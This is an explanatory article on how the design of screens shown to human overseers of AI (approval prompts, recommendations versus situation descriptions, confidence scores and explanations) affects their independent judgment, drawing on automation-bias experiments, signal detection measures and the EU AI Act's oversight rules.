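# How the Format of Options Shown to Human Overseers Affects Oversight of AI

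## What overseers are shown and how independent judgment is measured

Human oversight of AI means giving a person, the overseer, the power to accept, change or stop what an AI system decides or does. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, cockpits and software teams use it in some form, and a growing number of laws require it for decisions with serious consequences. The overseer rarely studies the whole situation from scratch and instead works from a screen. A designer has already chosen what the screen shows, which responses the overseer can give, and whether the AI's answer appears before or after the overseer has formed a judgment. These choices make up the format.

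An overseer is useful when they object to the AI's bad decisions and let the good ones pass. One who always agrees adds nothing, and one who objects at random only slows things down. To compare formats, researchers therefore need to measure how well overseers tell good decisions from bad ones, separately from their general tendency to agree or object.

### One decision, nine formats

In a hypothetical welfare office, an AI system checks housing-benefit claims against payroll data. It finds a payroll entry under a claimant's name and proposes stopping the payments because the claimant seems to have an undeclared job. The entry actually belongs to someone else with the same name, and a caseworker has to catch the error. Depending on the format, the caseworker sees one of the following.

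| Format | What appears on the screen | What the caseworker can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | "Stop payments on this claim?" | Allow or refuse |
| Command display | "Stop payments: undeclared income" | Any decision |
| Status display | "Payroll entry under claimant's name; dates of birth not compared" | Any decision |
| Evidence-only display | The payroll entry, the claim form and the claimant's letters, with no verdict | Any decision |
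| Ranked list | Stop, ask for documents, reduce, continue, in the AI's order of preference | Pick one |
| Prediction set | "Stop" and "ask for documents", a shortlist built to contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases | Pick one; some versions allow answers off the list |
| Devil's-advocate display | The recommendation to stop, plus the case against it: the employer is 300 miles from the claimant's home | Keep or drop the recommendation |
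| Consultancy | One AI adviser's argument for stopping | Stop or continue |
| Debate | Two AI advisers' arguments, one for stopping and one for continuing | Stop or continue |

The mistake is easy to find in some rows and very hard to find in others. A caseworker who sees the payroll entry and the claim form side by side can notice that the dates of birth differ. A caseworker who sees the approval prompt has to become suspicious before looking for the mistake. The permitted answers also matter, because the sensible response here is to write to the claimant and ask, and the approval prompt has no button for that.

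The office could show any of the displays in the table immediately, or it could have the caseworker record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's contribution.

### The ten levels of automation

An early catalogue of such arrangements came out of undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles, with their manipulator arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Their scale of ten levels became the standard way to talk about who decides what. In paraphrase:

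1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
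9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 6 are formats for an overseer: the full list, the shortlist, the single recommendation, the approval prompt and the veto window. A level 5 system acts only if the overseer approves, whereas a level 6 system acts unless the overseer vetoes. If the caseworker is at lunch, a proposal to stop the claimant's payments therefore takes effect at level 6 but not at level 5. From level 7 upwards, the overseer can at best undo what has already happened.

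Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it puts everything on one line, so that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes treating the two as separate dimensions and aiming for designs that score high on both. In the welfare office, for example, software could fetch and compare every record automatically while a caseworker makes every decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already refined the scale in 2000 by splitting the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and allowing a different degree of automation at each. An evidence-only display automates the first stage and perhaps some of the second. An approval prompt appears only after the system has completed the first three stages out of the overseer's sight.

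Neither scheme can easily represent the order of presentation, or a display that presents the case against the system's own proposal. Both describe how work is divided between person and machine, but not how that division affects the person's judgment.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the automation does not flag, instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center on five studies, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a caseworker never looks at a fraudulent claim because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or even when that information contradicts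 it. The caseworker who stops the payments although the screen shows the wrong date of birth makes this second kind of error.

The first of Skitka's studies shows both. Eighty undergraduates at a simulated flight display kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map could not. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

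Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (about 41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%), although the correct reading was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six.

*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports only those percentages and treats them as grounds for alarm about cockpit design. Skitka's own report also shows that the aided group did better across all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against the unaided group's 83.68. The aided group had about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth having if it fails rarely enough and its failures do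 no more harm than its successes do good, though the second condition is doubtful in aviation.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found the same pattern in medicine. In their study, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of drugs contained one dangerous error. In some scenarios the software raised an alert for the error, in some it did no checking, and in some it missed the error and raised a false alert about a safe drug. The students missed the dangerous prescription 49.1% of the time with no alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect ones. A false alert led them to withhold the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with about 7% when the software gave no advice. Longer drug lists and interruptions made no significant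 difference, which is some evidence against the idea that automation bias only affects overloaded people.

Skitka told Aviation Today that people do this partly because they like short cuts. The same article also lists the reduced effort that occurs when people share a task, a diffusion of responsibility onto the machine, and deference to the computer as an authority. Overseers can still make the error after looking at the evidence. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information needed to refute it, an effect known as looking but not seeing. Professional training does not reliably prevent the error either. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. Those pilots later stated on a questionnaire that such a message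 alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

A related tendency is anchoring, which in general psychology means that the first number or answer people see influences their next judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to oversight: people more readily agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring doesn't require any particular faith in machines, since a colleague's guess would have a similar effect. Warning overseers or letting them watch the system fail might therefore help with excessive deference to the computer, but the obvious way to address anchoring is to change when overseers see the system's answer.

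### Why two checks are worth less when one leaks into the other

Adding a human check helps because only the AI errors that the overseer misses get through. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the overseer would miss 20% of those errors when examining cases without first seeing the AI's answer. Then 2% of all cases end in an uncaught error. If seeing the AI's answer first raises the overseer's miss rate to 60%, that share rises to 6%, or 60 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 20.

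In general,

P(error gets through) = P(AI is wrong) × P(overseer misses it, given that the AI is wrong).

The second factor is easy to get wrong. The overseer's ordinary miss rate, measured on a normal mix of cases without AI, can be too low an estimate for two reasons. One is the influence of the display, as in the rise from 20% to 60%. A rise of that size is in line with the experiments above, where Skitka's participants went from missing 3% to missing 41%.

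The other reason is that some cases are hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit for errors that clinicians and language models share. It cites screening mammography, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI. If an overseer misses 20% of problems overall but 40% of the ones that fool the AI, then 4% of cases go wrong before the overseer has seen anything the AI produced. Rearranging the screen can't remove that overlap, although showing better evidence might reduce it. The audit would compare clinicians and models on the same cases and count how often both fail. Current reporting standards for clinical AI don't require this, as far as the paper's authors know. The proposal is still conceptual and has no measurements from a working clinic.

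An overseer can also do harm by blocking the AI when it is right. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the overseer blocks one in twenty of those, 4.5% of all cases are needlessly refused. That is more than the 2% of cases in which an error slips past an independent overseer, though a needless refusal may be much easier to correct.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually describe the two failures as kinds of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. They report that over-reliance is commonly defined as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

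The common definition of over-reliance is flawed because it counts mistakes people would have made without the advice. In the prescribing experiment, students missed 77.8% of the dangerous prescriptions when the alerts were wrong, but the same students missed 49.1% with no software. The wrong alerts account for the other 28.7 percentage points. A useful measure of over-reliance therefore compares how people perform when given wrong advice with how they, or similar people, perform unaided. The experiment also found under-reliance, with students overriding a correct alert and prescribing the dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios.

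*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measures reliance on AI by comparing reviewers who saw AI recommendations with reviewers who did not. A default judgment is a court ruling against a party who never responded to the claim, and reviewers check whether the paperwork meets each legal requirement. The study counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed an incorrect recommendation on an item that unassisted reviewers got right. It credits the AI with helping only where assisted reviewers followed a correct recommendation on an item that unassisted reviewers got wrong. By these measures, assisted reviewers relied on some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, while assisted reviewers matched or exceeded the AI's accuracy on most requirements.

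Agreement with the AI cannot measure independent judgment. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who complies with an accurate system will look like a good decision-maker without having exercised any discernment. Asking people how much they trust the system does not work either. Skitka's participants thought their aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. By their own estimate, they should have been checking it constantly, yet they followed most of its wrong directives.

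Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used novices, people without special knowledge of the task. This limits what the literature, and any work that builds on it, can show about experts. A radiologist or an experienced programmer has more knowledge to rely on when the AI is wrong, but may also be quicker to dismiss it when it is right.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Counting over-reliance and under-reliance separately doesn't show whether an overseer who catches more bad decisions has become better at spotting them or just readier to object to everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They describe the overseer's task as detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs among sound ones, and consider oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks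 that the system would otherwise pose.

Two proportions go into the calculation. Let a hit be an objection to a bad action, and let H be the share of bad actions to which the overseer objects. Let a false alarm be an objection to a good action, and let F be the share of good actions to which the overseer objects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

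d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is about 0.84 and Z(0.05) is about −1.64.

In the model behind the formulas, every action gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad actions look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some good actions look odd. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions of bad and good actions. When d' = 0, the overseer cannot tell bad actions from good ones. The criterion, c, is how suspicious an action must look before the overseer objects, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the overseer objects readily.

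The sign of c depends on which answer counts as a hit, so comparing studies can be confusing. Benk and Miller used word puzzles and counted a correct "yes, the theme is there" as a hit. They found that AI recommendations lowered c with no significant effect on d', meaning that people said yes on less evidence. If a hit is instead a correct objection to an AI action, needing less evidence to agree corresponds to a higher c.

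A designer can use this distinction to judge what a format has achieved. A red warning banner on every request might well produce more objections, to good and bad actions alike. That is a change in c, which a manager could also produce by telling overseers to be stricter. Raising d' requires a cue on the screen that differs between good and bad cases and that the overseer can notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, includes this as a precondition, which it calls information detection. Poor interfaces, badly arranged cues, too little time, tiredness, low motivation and lack of training can all interfere with it. In the welfare office, the date of birth is the cue that separates good cases from bad, so an approval prompt that omits it limits the caseworker's d', however conscientious the caseworker is.

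### A thousand actions, ten of them bad

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are bad. Four overseers review them.

| Overseer | Bad actions caught | Good actions refused | Approval rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% | 99.0% | undefined | undefined |
| Refuses 58 at random | about 0.6 | about 57 | 94.2% | 93.3% | 0 | 1.57 |
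| Careful | 8 | 50 | 94.2% | 94.8% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Careful but reluctant | 5 | 7 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 2.5 | 1.23 |

The overseer who approves everything has the best accuracy in the table and provides no oversight whatever. Accuracy counts every correct decision equally, and 990 of the 1,000 correct decisions are approvals that require no thought. (The formulas give no answer here because Z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually adjust the counts slightly to avoid this, and with so few bad cases the adjustment can itself distort the result.)

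For the careful overseer, H is 8/10 and F is 50/990, or about 0.05. So d' is 0.84 + 1.64, roughly 2.5, and c is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.64), which is 0.40. This overseer's approval rate is 94.2%, exactly the same as that of the one who refuses at random, so the rate alone can't distinguish excellent discernment from none. Publishing how often users of a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code approve its requests therefore doesn't show whether those users are paying attention.

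The last two rows have almost the same d', meaning the two overseers tell good actions from bad about equally well. The reluctant overseer needs stronger evidence before objecting, and so lets through five bad actions instead of the careful overseer's two. But the reluctant overseer also objects to fewer good actions, which raises accuracy from 94.8% to 98.8%. Rewarding reviewers for accuracy would therefore encourage them to let more bad actions through.

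Which of the two overseers does better depends on how harmful bad actions and wrongful refusals are, which d' and c don't measure. Compared with approving everything, the careful overseer prevents 8 bad actions but wrongly refuses 50 good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad action does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Wiping a customer database clearly does, but sending a badly formatted email probably doesn't. Compared with the reluctant overseer, the careful one prevents 3 more bad actions but makes 43 more wrongful refusals, which is worthwhile only if a bad action is more than 14 times as harmful.

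Measuring judgment this way is difficult in practice because somebody has to know which actions were bad, and bad actions are rare. Had the careful overseer caught 7 or 9 of the ten, d' would have been 2.2 or 2.9, so a single case changes it considerably. One remedy is to plant known faults among the real cases and count how many the overseer finds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with generative models that build, defend and test software, recommends tracking the catch rate on these seeded faults over time, and also measuring it periodically with the reviewer working unaided. It also recommends comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is known to err, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. Frequent overrides don't show good judgment, however, since the overseer who refuses 58 actions at random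 also overrides often. Seeded faults measure vigilance only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### What the law asks of overseers

Legislators have mostly not asked for such measurements. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision where federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State allows certain uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". Green finds that such policies rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most research, in Green's reading, suggests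 that they cannot do so reliably. The presence of a human reviewer also makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and when it fails, the blame falls on a low-ranking official instead of on the agency or the vendor.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms. Before adopting one, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. The proposal would not abolish human review or ban algorithms outright.

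The evidence supports Green's premise only in part. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concedes that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects, and that it is odd to ask people to supervise a machine that an organisation bought because it outperforms them. But it also cites cases where human operators caught automated errors, and the court reviewers described above caught most of them. The flight and prescribing experiments suggest that people can fail at oversight either because they lack the knowledge or because the automated aid suppresses an ability they have. The medical students missed half of the dangerous prescriptions with no AI involved, so their gap in knowledge came first. Skitka's unaided participants missed only 3% of the critical events, so people had the ability and the automated aid suppressed it. In that second situation, a change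 of format could recover some of the lost performance.

The most detailed of the legal requirements is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be in a position to:

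- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

Most of these items give the overseer a power or some knowledge, but the item on automation bias asks only for awareness. Skitka's participants knew that their aid was fallible, and Lyell and colleagues told their students to double-check every alert against a drug reference that was always available. Both groups still followed most of the false advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, also argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context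 as causes of the bias. It questions how well anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

One rule in Article 14 comes closer to specifying a format. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. How much the second person helps depends on what both have seen. The earlier figures illustrate this, assuming the two people's misses are otherwise unrelated. If both judge the faces independently of the AI and each misses 20% of its errors, 4% of the errors get past both of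 them, so with an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, only 0.4% of cases go wrong. If both look at the AI's match first and each misses 60%, 36% of the errors get past both, and 3.6% of cases go wrong, compared with 2% for a single overseer who judged the faces independently.

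## A single recommendation compared with a description of the situation

The figures above are based on the assumption that seeing the AI's answer first raises an overseer's miss rate from 20% to 60%. The actual increase depends partly on whether the overseer sees a command display, which shows a recommended action, or a status display, which only describes the situation.

### How a recommendation changes the overseer's work

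A caseworker without a recommendation reads the payroll entry, the claim form and the letters, thinks of what the office could do, and picks an option. If there is a recommendation to stop the payments, they consider that first. This anchors their judgment, so they may never think of writing to the claimant.

Given a recommendation to stop the payments, the caseworker may also feel that the job is done once they see that the payroll entry supports it, before they have compared the dates of birth. The recommendation also makes the caseworker's question easier. They only have to decide whether stopping the payments is acceptable, which they can do by failing to find an objection, instead of comparing several options for the claim. They can therefore approve a proposal that is worse than an option nobody considered.

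Eye-tracking gives some direct evidence of the shorter search. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which ten readers of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) examined cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. In images where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in those images (0.44 against 0.47) and stayed on each point for slightly less time.

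Such small changes in looking can hardly explain the whole drop. The readers may also have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious, which in signal detection terms is a higher criterion. That would fit their results on healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, where they correctly cleared 39% of cases with the tool and only 21% without it. But everyone read without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the tool's influence from the effect of a second round. The tool made no recommendation in words, but readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, so a display that only points things out can still cause errors of omission.

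### Icing on the approach to landing

The classic comparison of status and command displays comes from aviation and concerns ice on aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that ice changes how an aircraft performs and responds to its controls, but pilots cannot easily sense those changes. Existing sensors mostly detect the ice, and its thickness is a poor guide to its effect. In the 1994 accident near Roselawn, Indiana, the flight data recorder logged 96 measurements, many of them relevant to what went wrong, but the crew had no access to an analysis of them during the flight. The proposed smart icing system would estimate the effect of the ice from the aircraft's behaviour and report it to the pilots.

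Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared a status display, which described the icing condition, with a command display, which recommended a response. Of 27 pilots, nine used the status display, nine used the command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches involving icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

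When the information was accurate, both displays helped pilots handle the ice. When it was inaccurate, both groups did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid.

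A likely reason is that a pilot given a wrong description still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the description doesn't match how the aircraft is flying. A wrong instruction removes that step. The problem is worse in unfamiliar conditions, where the pilot has less knowledge with which to question the aid. With nine pilots in each group, the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

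*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system gave prescriptive recommendations, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system instead attached descriptive flags to the cases, participants' decisions remained unbiased.

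That is good when the AI is biased, but a flag that people can ignore when it is wrong may also not help them much when it is right. In the icing experiment, however, the status display did improve performance when it was accurate.

### Choosing an airport

A more recent study of pilots shows how hard it is to describe a situation neutrally. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a tablet display. The first, a baseline, listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The second ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The third gave continuous hints, highlighting possible problems in yellow and red from normal flight onwards, without recommending an airport. The fourth gave hints during normal flight and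 recommendations in the emergency.

The revealing scenario was a flight from Egypt to Hamburg, where a power cut had closed the airport. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. The system did not account for the other aircraft that would be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information shown in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without considering the traffic.

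| Version | Over-reliant choice of Hanover | Compared with baseline (one-sided test) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | p = 0.02 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | p = 0.14 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | p = 0.28 |

Only the recommendations version differed significantly from the baseline, and that result would not have been significant if one of the six pilots had chosen another airport (p would have been about 0.06 on the same test). The study also does not establish that hints are safer than recommendations, since a gap between 6 of 8 and 4 of 8 could easily be chance (p is about 0.3 on the same test).

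Two pilots in the recommendations group thought about the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. One pilot who saw hints followed by recommendations described being tempted to go along with the recommendation: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." Zhang and colleagues call this backward reasoning, from a proposed answer back to the facts. In an earlier scenario, an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, all eight pilots in the recommendations group started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight with hints came up with their own options.

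However, the hints could influence pilots' choices. Several airports near Hamburg, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the system highlighted in red. Pilots using the baseline display noted the wet runways and moved on. Many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, although they judged the runways perfectly usable, and one admitted that it had drawn them towards Hanover. Colouring Berlin red came close to recommending against it, even though the display never recommended Hanover. A status display can therefore work like a command display if its designer has already decided which facts to present as unfavourable.

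A recommendation does not always change the decision. In a medical emergency over the Atlantic, the system recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight with no AI. Recommendations also didn't save time compared with hints in any scenario, apparently because pilots had to review them. The fastest group in the medical emergency prepared a plan using the hints and then saw a recommendation confirming it. It was 82 seconds faster on average than the group with recommendations alone, though the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.07). Some pilots suggested going further and showing the recommendation only after they had reached their own decision.

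### What experience protects against

These pilots were professionals, but the study did not compare novices with experts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps determine what happens to the patient next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

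| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an observer on an ordinary day would have seen little difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of the cases. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

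These falls in accuracy do not measure over-reliance, because every reading came with a suggestion. The experiment cannot show how the same radiologists would have done on the 12 cases unaided, and some of those cases may have been harder. The 30% error rate among the last 40 cases is also high, and ten correct suggestions in a row were likely to build trust before the errors began. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as demonstrations. It also describes a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Dratsch and colleagues' figures describe what happens when the AI is wrong, which is the situation an overseer is there to handle, but they do not show whether a hospital should use it.

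*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison, on a smaller scale. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries). On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, whereas experience gave only partial protection in the mammography study. The samples are too small to explain the difference, but a false mark on a scan may be easier for an expert to dismiss than a wrong category.

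### Showing how confident the system is

In the press release, Dratsch suggested showing users the system's confidence, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment tested none of these safeguards. The best evidence for showing confidence again comes from research on pilots and icing.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a decision aid for icing and had each fly 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated more accurately how often the aid was right. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, so they were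 not simply following the aid more readily.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who knows only that it is 90% reliable has no reason to check one case more carefully than another. Now suppose the display shows 98% confidence in 800 of the cases and 58% in the other 200, and that both figures are accurate. The 800 cases then contain 16 errors and the 200 contain 84. By concentrating on the 200, the overseer closely checks a fifth of the cases and has a chance to catch 84 of the 100 errors.

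All of this depends on the figures being accurate. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the 200 cases would contain about 20 errors, and the overseer would approve the other 80 errors with a false sense of security. Zhang and colleagues warn that well-calibrated confidence is often hard to achieve and that models can be wrong with high confidence. A confidence score also usually comes with a verdict, and in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, showing both with an explanation led to over-reliance.

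### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation seems a more promising remedy because a bad reason might expose a bad answer, but people often trust an AI's answer more just because it comes with an explanation. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze in which an AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the answer or solve the maze, in which case the AI was no help. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may require an exhaustive search, whereas checking one takes time proportional to its length. This check can only confirm that the maze has a way out, because a drawn path that crosses a wall does not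 prove that there is none.

Most explanations in the research instead list the inputs that counted most towards the AI's answer. Such a list describes the AI's calculation but doesn't show whether the answer is right. In the welfare office, a note that the payroll match contributed most to the recommendation could be true and still not help the caseworker notice that the dates of birth differ.

Fok and Weld classified 29 experimental tests from earlier papers. In five, they judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation produced the same benefit. New experiments are a fairer test of this pattern, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already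 known.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) support the claim in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. Some answers were right and others wrong, and they came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

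*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, uses this experiment to distinguish cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. A link to a source can be either kind of cue. It helps people check the answer if they open it, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely opened the links.

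*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that are hard to verify. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy improved, mainly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

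Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. This raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. If overriding wrong advice counts as a hit, d', which measures how well people told wrong advice from correct advice, was about 0.31 without the separate assessments and 0.30 with them. Their reluctance to override, measured by c, rose from 0.36 to 0.51. Conflicts between the two assessments could not help participants spot errors in this experiment, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. They might help with a system whose errors do cluster where its assessments conflict. Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four versions of the display,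 and participants would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that easier checking helps. In the study, 162 people judged AI-generated answers about three science articles, and 70% of the answers were correct on average. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs from it, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

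| What people saw | Average time per correct judgment | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% |

The explanation made judgments fastest, so it would rank as the best of the three aids on speed alone, but it also made people significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. The paragraphs saved time without this effect, although people who saw them accepted somewhat too few answers.

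But the people who saw the explanation could not consult the article, so they had nothing to verify the answer against. The explanation made it easier to reach a decision without making it easier to check one. The instructions probably made things worse. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, when they had prompted that AI to justify the answer. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. The result is strong evidence against that kind of explanation, and weaker evidence against explanations that quote the passage they rely on.

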